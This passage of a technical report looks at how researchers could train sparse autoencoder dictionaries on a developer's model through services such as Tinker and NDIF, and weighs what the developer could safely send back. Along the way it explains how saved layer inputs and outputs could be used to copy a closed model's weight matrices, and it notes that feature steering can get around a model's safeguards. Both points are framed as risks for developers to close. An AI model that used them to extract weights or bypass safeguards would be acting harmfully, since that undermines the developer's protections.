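Thinking Machines reveals little by letting users download adapters, because Tinker works only with open-weight models (1 billion to over a trillion parameters), which anyone can already download. An adapter for a closed model would reveal at least the sizes of the matrices it fits. Tinker is therefore not evidence that the developer of a closed model would let researchers download a dictionary.

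Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, is useful mainly as an example of an interface. It falls between offering researchers a fixed menu, which allows no new methods, and running their code on the developer's machines, which requires a review that is hard to do. The customer's code stays on the customer's computer and can only call functions that Thinking Machines has written. For dictionaries, one function could compute the gradient on the next batch of stored activations, another could update the dictionary, and a third could report the error, L0 and the number of dead features. Researchers could then invent their own learning-rate schedules or decide when to revive dead features without needing to see any activations.

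A new loss function is harder to allow because it has to compare the reconstruction with the original activation. Running it on the researcher's computer would require the developer to send the activation there, so new loss functions would still have to run on the developer's machines after a review.

Other companies have adopted the same pattern. Baseten's *Training client* also has `forward_backward` and `sample`, and customers submit each long operation and collect its result later. Errors in a request appear on submission, and customers can submit several operations without waiting for the first to finish. Both features would help a researcher whose dictionary job runs on remote machines.

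### NDIF: running an experiment inside a shared model

Northeastern University developed NDIF in partnership with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, it hosts open models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and researchers can use it for free. Public money supports NDIF, which uses resources of a national programme for AI research, according to the US National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Its future therefore depends more on grants than on sales. Users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, but people anywhere can run the software on their own hardware.

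Remote access is useful even for models that anyone can download, because the largest ones are too big for most research groups to run. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 papers on the internals of open models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In 2019 and 2020, the typical newly released open model was 2.7 times the size of the typical model in this research, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times the size. So even if a developer published its weights, small groups would still need someone to run the model for them.

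Researchers use NDIF through nnsight, a Python library. In one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "The truth is the", and the researcher sets three numbers inside one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10. The model then continues with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes three lines of code, and in the 2024 design a request like this goes through five steps:

1. The library downloads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but none of its weights.
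2. The researcher writes the experiment inside a marked block of code. Python does not run this block in the usual way. Instead, the library records each operation for later, which programmers call deferred execution. It can also check that the shapes of the vectors fit together.
3. The library sends the recorded operations to NDIF as a structured text file.
4. NDIF inserts the operations at the right points in a run of the full model, which is already in the memory of its GPUs.
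5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher has marked with `.save()`. It deletes every other value as soon as no remaining operation needs it.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the recorded operations an intervention graph. They treat the model and the researcher's experiment as two graphs, in which arrows connect values to the operations that use or produce them. A "getter" is an arrow from a value in the model to an operation in the experiment, so it reads an activation. A "setter" is an arrow from a value in the experiment to an operation in the model, so it changes what the model does next. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment can read layer 5 and change layer 20, but it can't read layer 20 and change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

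Collecting activations for a dictionary requires only getters, while measuring loss recovered also requires a setter to insert the reconstruction. NDIF also handles one of the complications Goodfire had to work around. If a model's layer is split across several GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces, passes the complete vector to the researcher's operations, and splits it again afterwards.

Many researchers share one loaded copy of each model on NDIF. Any changes an experiment makes to the model apply only to that run, so they don't affect the next user. The 2024 version handled requests for a model one at a time, and in tests with up to 100 simulated users, the typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

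The software has changed since then. In version 0.6.2, NDIF's *nnsight* captures the researcher's code itself and runs it alongside the model, pausing the code when it needs an activation that the model hasn't computed yet. This makes nnsight closer to ordinary Python, but it would make it harder for a developer to protect secrets, because software can go through a list of recorded operations one by one, whereas code can do the same thing in many different ways. NDIF has a whitelist of Python modules for remote jobs.

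### Could NDIF train a dictionary?

A researcher can group many runs of a model into a session, which NDIF receives as a single request. Later runs can use values from earlier ones without sending them to the researcher's computer and back, so a session can contain a whole training loop.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide code that trains a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 70B in this way. NDIF creates the adapter's weights on its own machines, updates them after each batch and sends them to the researcher at the end. In this toy task, the adapter learns from 100 copies of a blank prompt to make the model answer "Paris".

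Another of their examples is closer to a dictionary. It trains a single matrix to predict one layer's output from the previous layer's output, with the squared error as the loss. This is only a sketch of what such a job might look like: the training data are five words, and the matrix has the right width for Llama 3.1 8B but not for the 405-billion-parameter model that the code names. Still, it would take few changes to turn the loop into one for a sparse autoencoder. In outline:

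```
with model.session(remote=True):
    sae = SparseAutoencoder(width=65536, k=64).save()
    optimiser = Adam(sae.parameters(), lr=0.0003)
    for batch in text:
        with model.trace(batch):
            x = model.model.layers[20].output[0].detach()
            loss = ((x - sae(x)) ** 2).mean()
            loss.backward()
        optimiser.step()
        optimiser.zero_grad()
```

This job would return only the dictionary, because nothing else is marked with `.save()`. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders among the kinds of research they want to support, but no published dictionary appears to have been trained on NDIF.

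The loop above faces practical obstacles. It does not mix activations from different documents, so it would need an activation buffer on NDIF's machines. The dictionary would also have to fit in memory alongside a model that other people are using. For the example dictionary of 65,536 features on a model as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking, the weights, the gradients and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight would take up about 15 GB at four bytes per number.

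The most serious obstacle is that the job would occupy the shared model for hours, whereas NDIF is intended for tasks that can last as little as a fraction of a second. A loop like this would also collect new activations for every dictionary instead of reusing one set across jobs.

### What the speed tests mean for a long job

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same software directly on a powerful machine. Their test was activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from the run on one prompt into the run on another to see how the prediction changes. They used 32 prompts and models from Meta's older OPT family. The times are in seconds:

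| Model size | Own machine: loading the model | Own machine: experiment | NDIF: setup | NDIF: experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

The experiment itself took longer on NDIF at every model size, by 0.85 seconds for the largest model and 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for the others. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute the difference to communication and describe it as roughly constant. NDIF saves time overall on larger models only because it has already loaded them. The researchers say it becomes faster at about 3 billion parameters, although the sum of their two timings is already slightly lower for NDIF at 1.3 billion.

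This saving of 23 seconds makes no difference to dictionary training, because the job would load the model once and then run it for hours. A shared model that is already loaded would be much more useful after training, when a researcher might steer a feature on a few prompts, look at the results and try again.

The communication delay matters more, because it recurs with every request. The example job in the previous section has about 732,000 training steps. If a researcher directed each step from their own computer, as Tinker's customers do, a half-second delay per step would add more than four days to training that would otherwise take an estimated 12 GPU-hours. Submitting many steps in advance, as Baseten allows, would hide much of the delay, but then the researcher could not react to each result. It would be simpler to send the whole loop or specification at once and receive a progress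 report every thousand steps or so.

These tests do not show how fast NDIF could harvest billions of activations. The harvesting tool *vLLM-Lens* collected activations 10.6 times as fast as nnsight 0.6.3 when both used the vLLM inference server, but that test left out remote execution. A newer version of nnsight, still in development at the time, was about as fast as *vLLM-Lens* on a single machine. A developer would be wise to use one tool for short experiments and another for large harvests.

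### Where the researcher's code runs

Petals, another system for sharing large models, splits a model across many volunteers' computers, each of which runs a few layers. To change an activation, a researcher has to receive it from the network, alter it on their own computer and send it back.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF on the same hardware, over a connection of about 60 MB a second. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was clearly faster at activation patching because it altered the activations and computed the resulting score on the server, then returned only the score.

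The same reasoning applies to dictionaries, at a much larger scale. Over that connection, the 43 TB of raw activations in the example job would take more than eight days to reach the researcher, while the finished 1.9 GB dictionary would take about half a minute. This is a good practical reason to train next to the model even if the activations are not secret.

Anthropic has its own system, Garçon, for staff who study its models. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, Garçon lets researchers run any code they like to inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. This makes it unsafe for researchers to share a copy of a model, so each needs a separate one, which takes a lot of computing.

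Anthropic has already built Garçon, a system for remote research on its closed models, which suggests that engineering is not the main barrier. But Garçon's users are Anthropic employees, and Anthropic may not trust outsiders with activations in the same way. Dictionary training need not require separate copies of the model, since the developer could give each researcher's job an isolated GPU and stored activations to read from.

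### Could the developer of a closed model adopt NDIF's design?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge NDIF's lack of access to closed models as a key limitation. They believe companies could adopt the design while keeping their weights secret, and they encourage companies to do so. NDIF's server code is public, so a developer could build on it. No developer appears to have opened such a service to outside researchers.

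A developer would first have to restrict what researchers can read. nnsight gives access to the input and output of every part of a model, and many of these parts just multiply their input by a weight matrix W. Suppose the input has m coordinates. A researcher could save m independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as the columns of Y. Then

Y = WX, and therefore W = YX⁻¹

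With a few thousand tokens, or a few tens of thousands for the widest matrices, the researcher could copy that part of the model almost exactly. This does no harm on NDIF, because anyone can download W, but on a closed model a researcher could repeat the procedure for one matrix after another. NDIF's safeguards don't address this, because they are meant to stop users from interfering with one another and to keep use within each model's access rules.

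The developer could allow access to the residual stream at only a few layers and let `.save()return` only the dictionary and approved scores. Even then, a researcher's code could copy activations into the dictionary before saving it. Software could trace each saved value in an intervention graph back through the operations that produced it and reject any graph that didn't match an approved pattern. Free-form code would still need a human reviewer. If the developer approved only a few hook points, loss functions and outputs, this would be much like the menu of settings in a specification.

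NDIF encourages researchers to develop an experiment on a small model on their own computer and then use nnsight to run the same code on a large model remotely. A developer that accepted specifications could usefully copy this approach by publishing its training program. Researchers could then test a specification on an open model and correct most of its mistakes before submitting it.

### The three services compared

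Only OpenAI's service covers a closed model, and only NDIF gives access to activations. No service appears to offer outsiders both.

| What dictionary training needs | OpenAI fine-tuning | Tinker | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model | Yes | No | No |
| Activations from a chosen hook point | No | No | Yes |
| Training of a separate network on activations | No, it changes the model | No, it trains an adapter | Yes, in sample code |
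| Control over the loss | Three methods, one of which accepts the customer's own grader | Customer's own loss function | Researcher's own loss function |
| A long run without supervision | Yes | No, the customer's program directs each step | Possible in a session, but the service suits short tasks |
| Trained weights for the researcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy of the model's weights | Yes | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
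| Availability in December 2026 | Active existing customers, for new jobs until January 6, 2027 | Paying customers | Free to researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator |

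## What should the developer send back?

The developer could return one of four things:

- the scores alone
- the decoder, the matrix that holds each feature's direction
- the whole dictionary, which adds the encoder that works out which features are active
- access to an interface for querying a dictionary that stays on the developer's machines

A single feature illustrates how much a researcher can learn from each kind of return. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, that Anthropic trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Feature 31,164,353 of the largest responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's staff could run the model to study this feature. An outsider who had submitted the same training job could do much less with most of these returns,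 as the table shows. The table assumes that every return includes the scores.

| Task | Scores only | Decoder only | Whole dictionary | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare training settings by score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare, cluster and match feature directions | No | Yes | Yes | If the developer offers it |
| Study how the dictionary detects a feature | No | No | Yes | If the developer offers it |
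| Find the texts that activate a feature, and name it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Measure loss recovered on new text | No | No | No | If the developer offers it |
| Steer the model | No | No | No | If the developer offers it |

### Scores only

Each of Anthropic's three dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. From these figures, an outside researcher would learn that the largest dictionary had more than 20 million dead features, and could ask for a better way of reviving them in the next run. But the researcher would not learn what any of the features represent, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

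Scores are enough for research on dictionary training itself. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell roughly as a power law as they used more compute, and that the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. An outsider could run a similar study, or compare layers and dictionary types, without receiving any weights.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar scores don't guarantee similar features. A researcher who wants to know whether two runs found the same concepts needs at least their decoders.

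Scores reveal the least about the model, but a developer may still want to leave out some details. Anthropic did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots, citing "both safety and competitive reasons". A developer might also prefer to withhold the raw prediction errors used to calculate loss recovered, since they measure how well the model predicts text.

### The decoder alone

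The researcher now has a matrix with one column per feature, and column 31,164,353 is a list of numbers without a name. They can compare it with any other column by cosine similarity:

cos(d_i, d_j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Templeton and colleagues used it to look at the features around the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close by, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. An outsider with the decoder would find the same neighbours but would know them only by their column numbers.

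Features also split as dictionaries get wider. The smallest dictionary had one "San Francisco" feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, which were more specific. An outsider with all three decoders could find such splits by looking for columns that resemble several columns in a wider dictionary. They could count these splits across millions of features and measure how splitting depends on width, without knowing what any feature meant. They could also find groups of columns that resemble none in a smaller dictionary, such as the earthquake group Templeton and colleagues found.

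Several published studies of open models rely on decoder weights in this way:

- *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares dictionaries for a model before and after the removal of some of its weights. Its main measure counts two features as a match if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine is at least 0.7. The same measure could compare two versions of a closed model.
- *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looks for crowds of nearly identical directions, which would suggest that a dictionary was spending many features on one continuous concept. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B such crowding was rare, though some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.97.
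- *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) traces features from layer to layer by their decoder directions, because matching them by their activity takes a lot of data.

But two features with the same direction may be active on completely different text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that direction and activity do not constrain each other, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, suppose two dictionaries each represent the bridge with two features that point the same way, one active on English text and the other on Japanese. The English feature in the first dictionary and the Japanese feature in the second have a cosine of 1, yet they are never active on the same token. Perpendicular features can also be active on exactly the same tokens. An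 outsider who saw eleven columns close to one "San Francisco" column could therefore suspect a split but not confirm it.

### The whole dictionary

The dictionary computes how active each feature is by comparing the activation with that feature's row in the encoder. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why this row can differ from the feature's decoder direction. The decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, whereas the encoder also has to limit interference from features with overlapping directions. With both the encoder rows and the decoder directions, a researcher could test whether the encoder row for the bridge feature points partly away from the Alcatraz feature, as it might if the dictionary has to distinguish the two.

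Researchers can also use the encoder, not just the decoder, to match features between dictionaries. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched features from a general dictionary for Gemma with those from a dictionary for one subject area. Most features with a close match by decoder also had one by encoder, but a smaller group matched different features depending on the matrix used. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) applied both kinds of matching to dictionaries trained from different seeds. Features were less alike across seeds in wider dictionaries and more alike after longer training.

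The encoder adds little for many purposes. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) found that matching features between neighbouring layers worked about as well with the decoder alone as with both the encoder and decoder, but poorly with the encoder alone.

Without the model's activations, an outside researcher would have a working detector for the Golden Gate Bridge but nothing to run it on. The detector would become useful if the developer later published the model or gave the researcher some activations.

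This is also why a developer might hesitate to release the dictionary. Shevlane points out that nobody can take back information after sharing it, and that recipients can easily pass it on. If someone stole the model's weights, a released dictionary would help them steer the model, and Templeton and colleagues found that steering can get around a model's safeguards. However, the thief could also train a new dictionary, so withholding the developer's would mainly slow them down and make them use more computing power.

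### An interface to a dictionary that the developer keeps

With an interface, an outsider can find out that feature 31,164,353 is about the Golden Gate Bridge. In the simplest query, the outsider names a feature and asks for passages on which it is active. For this feature, Templeton and colleagues collected the passages with the highest activity and random samples from lower levels, and had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 examples from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all the passages with high activity were about the bridge, while those with low activity included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

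The choice of examples can determine a feature's label. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming features after their strongest examples, and argues that most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Researchers can settle such disputes only if they can request random examples at every activation level, rather than relying on examples the developer has picked.

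In a second kind of query, researchers submit a text and the developer returns the features that are active on it. Templeton and colleagues tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activity in every language. Researchers should be able to choose the text because the results can depend on it. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared five small dictionaries by their activity on children's stories, the differences between dictionaries were about 2.6% larger on stories about families than on stories about animals.

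As a third option, the developer can change a feature and send back only the text of the model's answer. To steer a model this way, Anthropic splits each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the part the dictionary missed. It sets one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen level, adds the missed part back unchanged, and runs the rest of the model on the sum. When Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded level, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

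Researchers also need to be able to switch features off. Templeton and colleagues set each feature to zero on two example prompts and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The change had a correlation of only 0.12 with how active the feature had been, but 0.81 with attribution, a quick estimate that multiplies a feature's activity by how sensitive the output is to its direction. An interface that listed only the most active features would therefore often point researchers to the wrong ones.

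This kind of access appeals to the developer because it offers control. The developer can require users to log in, monitor their queries and withdraw a function that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane compares such access to a keycard, which lets someone use a room without owning the building. But researchers lose all access if the service closes, and analysing all 34 million features through single queries would be very slow. The developer could reduce the delay by computing each feature's nearest neighbours once and publishing the list.

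Anthropic has published the neighbours of a few features without releasing the dictionary. For example, it lists Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and the film *Vertigo* among the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But Anthropic chose which neighbourhoods to describe, and an outside researcher would want to choose their own.

### What the returns disclose about the model and its data

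Any decoder reveals the model's internal width. Adding meaningless rows would not hide it, because anyone could count the independent directions its columns span. A model's width is a strong hint of its size, which Anthropic kept private. The decoder also shows how close together the model's features lie, but this is probably of limited use to a competitor without names for the features.

Activations and dictionaries pose very different risks of exposing training text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always give different activations, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. The algorithm requires the model itself, because it tries candidate tokens at each position in turn until the model produces a matching activation.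 The method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also needs the weights. Outsiders lack the weights, which gives some protection, but *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) also recovered inputs without access to them.

A dictionary doesn't store the activations for individual passages. Each direction is learned from billions of tokens, and no published study appears to have recovered training text from a dictionary's weights. But a dictionary can reveal which subjects its training text covered. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements common in the text almost always had their own feature, while rare ones did not. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

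Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionary on text that closely resembled Claude's own training text, so they could not tell which of the two determined the features. If a researcher specified a public dataset such as FineWeb, a list of the resulting features would probably reveal less about the developer's private data. Any trace of that data is easier to read in an interface than in a decoder, because an interface lets people name the features. The interface's example passages could also leak text directly. Anthropic avoided this by drawing its examples from two public datasets, the Pile and Common Crawl, but these contained none of the conversations used to fine-tune Claude.

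Weights can hold subtler traces too. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found that the vectors Qwen3.8-27B uses to represent tokens tended to be longer for more common tokens (a rank correlation of 0.68). Nobody appears to have looked for a similar pattern in decoder columns. A developer that returned only the decoder could remove any such pattern by scaling every column to length 1.

Items the developer sends back can also reveal more together than separately. If a researcher has the decoder and an interface reports f, the levels of all the features on a text, they can compute W_dec f + b_dec, which is the dictionary's approximation of the activation. With enough queries they could collect many approximate activations, and the arrangement is meant to keep activations private. A developer that releases decoders should limit how many feature levels the interface reports, and take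 into account that researchers can share files. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that outsiders can sometimes recover part of a closed model even through an ordinary interface.

### Hiding the coordinates with a secret rotation

A developer could return a dictionary in disguised coordinates. The reasoning here is this report's own, and no developer appears to have adopted the idea. The developer chooses a secret random d × d matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Q rotates the space, and perhaps reflects it, without stretching it. The activation x becomes Qx.

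To match, the developer replaces W_enc with W_enc Qᵀ, W_dec with Q W_dec and b_dec with Q b_dec. The new dictionary then gives

f′ = σ(W_enc QᵀQ x + b_enc) = f

x̂′ = Q W_dec f + Q b_dec = Q x̂

‖Qx − Qx̂‖² = (x − x̂)ᵀ QᵀQ (x − x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖²

(Q d_i) · (Q d_j) = d_iᵀ QᵀQ d_j = d_i · d_j

The first line shows that the same features are active at the same levels, so L0 is unchanged. The second and third show that the reconstruction rotates with the activation, so its error and the explained variance stay the same. The last line shows that the angles between features are unchanged. The bridge feature would keep the same neighbours, and the "San Francisco" feature would still split into eleven.

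The researcher can no longer compare feature directions with vectors that the developer has not rotated. On an open model, researchers can multiply feature j's direction d_j by the output vocabulary matrix, which holds a vector u_t for each token t. The product u_t · d_j estimates how much the feature directly promotes that token, and researchers may be able to name the feature from the highest-scoring tokens without any text. In two dimensions, suppose u_t and d_j are both (1, 0), so their product is 1. If the developer's rotation Q is a quarter turn, the researcher receives (0, 1) instead of d_j, and the product is 0. Without Q, the researcher cannot use these products to interpret the feature.

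A secret rotation would stop someone who had the model's vocabulary matrix from using it to name a dictionary's features. This protection matters only if outsiders obtain the matrix, which developers of closed models do not publish. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analysed the matrix by itself in three open models and found groups of tokens that point to the training data, such as English spellings from before the nineteenth century in Gemma 2 2B.

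The developer should rotate the finished dictionary instead of training on rotated activations. The Adam optimiser adjusts its steps separately for each coordinate, so training in different coordinates would produce a somewhat different dictionary. Rotating the example dictionary of 65,536 features would take about 13 trillion operations, a fraction of a second on one GPU.

Most researchers would lose little without the original coordinates, which are largely arbitrary. *QuaRot* (2024) describes a theorem that a transformer's weights and activations can be rotated together without changing its output. This holds directly for models that use RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, once its scaling factors have been absorbed into neighbouring matrices. Models that use the older LayerNorm need some rewriting first, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.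 *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that the coordinates of small models trained from different seeds differed by what looked like a random rotation. But researchers who study individual coordinates would lose out, because some coordinates carry unusually large values, which *QuaRot* uses rotation to spread out.

A rotation leaves the width and all the angles and lengths visible. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) use a secret rotation to hide a user's text from the company that runs an open model. Their best attacks recovered almost no tokens, but they stress that the method is not cryptography and leaves distances between vectors visible. A rotation also would not stop someone from copying a model from its activations, because by the theorem above, a copy in rotated coordinates would work as well as the original.

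The developer also has to decide how often to change Q. A new Q for every job would prevent researchers from comparing directions across jobs, and so rule out most of the decoder studies described above, including those on splitting. If every job used the same Q, one leak could expose them all. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that k independent pairs of matching vectors are enough to determine a rotation in k dimensions. For a model as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking, that means 7,168 activations in both original and rotated form. The paper adds that the finer structure of the data can sometimes reveal a rotation without any pairs.

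Undoing a rotation without pairs can be hard. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports an attempt to find one by fitting one model's weights to another's, but the fit also aligned unrelated models. Even so, a developer should treat the rotation as only a modest extra precaution. It should use one Q for all layers and jobs on a model version, and the same Q for later versions that researchers want to compare with it.

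## How much does the arrangement slow down tuning?

Researchers rarely get a good dictionary on the first attempt, so they look at its scores and features, change a setting and try again. The next attempt can start within minutes on their own machines, but a developer may put every attempt through a queue and a review. The total delay depends on how many attempts a researcher needs and how many of them can run at once.

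### Why one attempt is not enough

The main choices are the width, L0, the learning rate, the hook point and the text. Four widths, five values of L0, three learning rates, four layers and two kinds of text already make 480 combinations. Researchers can't safely settle these choices one at a time, because the best value of one depends on the others.

Sparsity depends on training length. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that with the same sparsity penalty, a dictionary for Gemma 4 26B had an L0 of 54 after ten passes through the data and 81 after twenty. The benefit of a wider dictionary also depends on training length. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, going from 64,000 to 128,000 features raised explained variance by 0.008 after 128 million tokens and by 0.017 after 1.28 billion. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*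 (2026) notes that finding a suitable width "currently requires manual sweeps".

The best type of dictionary can change with the layer. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, found that a dictionary with a sparsity penalty scored 12.5% on a measure of visual evidence at layer 2 of one model, while two TopK versions each scored 0.5%. At layer 26, one of those TopK versions scored 99.5%.

### What a wrong L0 does to the features

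Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off in which fewer active features are easier to read but a larger number reconstructs the activation better. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that a dictionary with a lower L0 learns the wrong features.

They first tested this on artificial activations made from features they had chosen themselves. The smallest test had five features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 tended to appear together with each of the others. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. The researchers then started a second dictionary at the correct answer but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer, and its directions for the other four features each absorbed some of feature 0. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent whenever the others were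 present, those directions absorbed a negative amount of it. The researchers suggest that a language model's feature for French poetry might come to include a negative amount of Harry Potter in the same way.

The training objective causes this because a dictionary limited to too few active features reconstructs activations better if each one also represents others that usually occur with it. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a dictionary trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the 50 correct directions, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore mean picking the wrong dictionary. Too high an L0 also mixed features but left many of them correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged every feature.

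Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers used sparse probing on more than 100 tasks for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on 500 million tokens at many values of L0. Probing worked best at an L0 around 200, while many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. The k of 64 in the example specification could therefore be too low.

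Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also offer a warning sign that requires only the decoder:

c_dec = the average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs of features i and j

When features mix, their directions overlap more and c_dec rises. In the artificial tests, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. An outsider could compute it from a returned decoder, even one in rotated coordinates, or the developer could report it as a score. On one Gemma layer, however, c_dec was almost flat over a wide range of L0. The researchers recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values of L0, and using it still requires training dictionaries at several values.

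In one result, dictionaries that began training with too high an L0 and came down to the correct value learned the right features, but those that started too low never fully recovered. A specification should therefore start L0 above the target and lower it, which could avoid a failed round.

### Why no single score picks the best dictionary

A dictionary with the right directions can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still get the feature levels wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in a two-dimensional space. Feature 1 lies along the first coordinate, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the second. If their true levels are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because features 2 and 3 mostly cancel out. The dictionary then assigns levels of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct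 the activation perfectly but make feature 2, the strongest, look weak and feature 3 look absent. Cui and colleagues prove that the problem goes away when features are so sparse that they almost never occur together.

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues measured how well reconstruction predicts usefulness. They compared seven types of dictionary on eight measures, at widths of about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK dictionaries reconstructed the model's behaviour best and Matryoshka dictionaries ranked in the lower half. But Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight measures, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200.

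Two of those five are the tests that switch features off, which Chanin later advised against. The other three still favour Matryoshka:

- Sparse probing.
- RAVEL, which tests whether a researcher can change one fact and leave related ones alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
- Feature absorption, in which a general feature fails on cases that a more specific one has taken over. A feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason.

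Other choices involve similar conflicts. Wider dictionaries reconstructed better and had features that were easier to label, but they had more absorption. A low L0 often made features easier for people to interpret, while a high one reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing results at about 200, so a researcher with a new model would want to try both ranges. Karvonen and colleagues also reject combining the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

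Small differences between dictionaries are even harder to judge. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin took four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed in one setting and trained each three times. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, a different dictionary scored best in each repetition. The measures' rankings correlated moderately when dictionaries were very different (0.44), but hardly at all for these similar ones (0.08).

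When a researcher asks the developer to try many settings, the developer therefore has to return all the scores and let the researcher choose the best dictionary. But some fine-tuning isn't worth a round of waiting, because the researcher couldn't tell from the available scores whether it had helped.

### An illustrative schedule

If a researcher needs twelve rounds of half-day training and the developer adds three days of queueing and review to each round, tuning takes 42 days instead of 6. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how long the wait would be. In general, the total time is n × (t + w), where n is the number of rounds, t is the training time per round and w is the wait per round.

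| Way of working | Rounds | Days per round | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the researcher's own machines | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Through the developer, one trial at a time | 12 | 3.5 | 42 |
| Through the developer, in three batches | 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

Batching saves most of the lost time if the developer runs each batch's trials in parallel. But it takes more trials than running them one at a time, because a researcher who sees each result before choosing the next setting can skip unpromising ones. Three batches of 16 trials, 48 in all, might replace the original twelve. The first batch could test eight values of L0 with two types of dictionary, the second could try different learning rates with the best of these, and the third could repeat the leading candidates with other seeds.

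The developer could also shorten the wait by having software release scores without human review, since a researcher using a fixed menu mostly needs scores during tuning. A person would then review only the final dictionary. If this cut the wait to half a day, even twelve separate rounds would take only 12 days.

### Many settings, one harvest

The 48 trials are affordable only if they share activations. At the earlier estimates of 476 GPU-hours for a harvest and 12 for training a dictionary of 65,536 features, the totals are:

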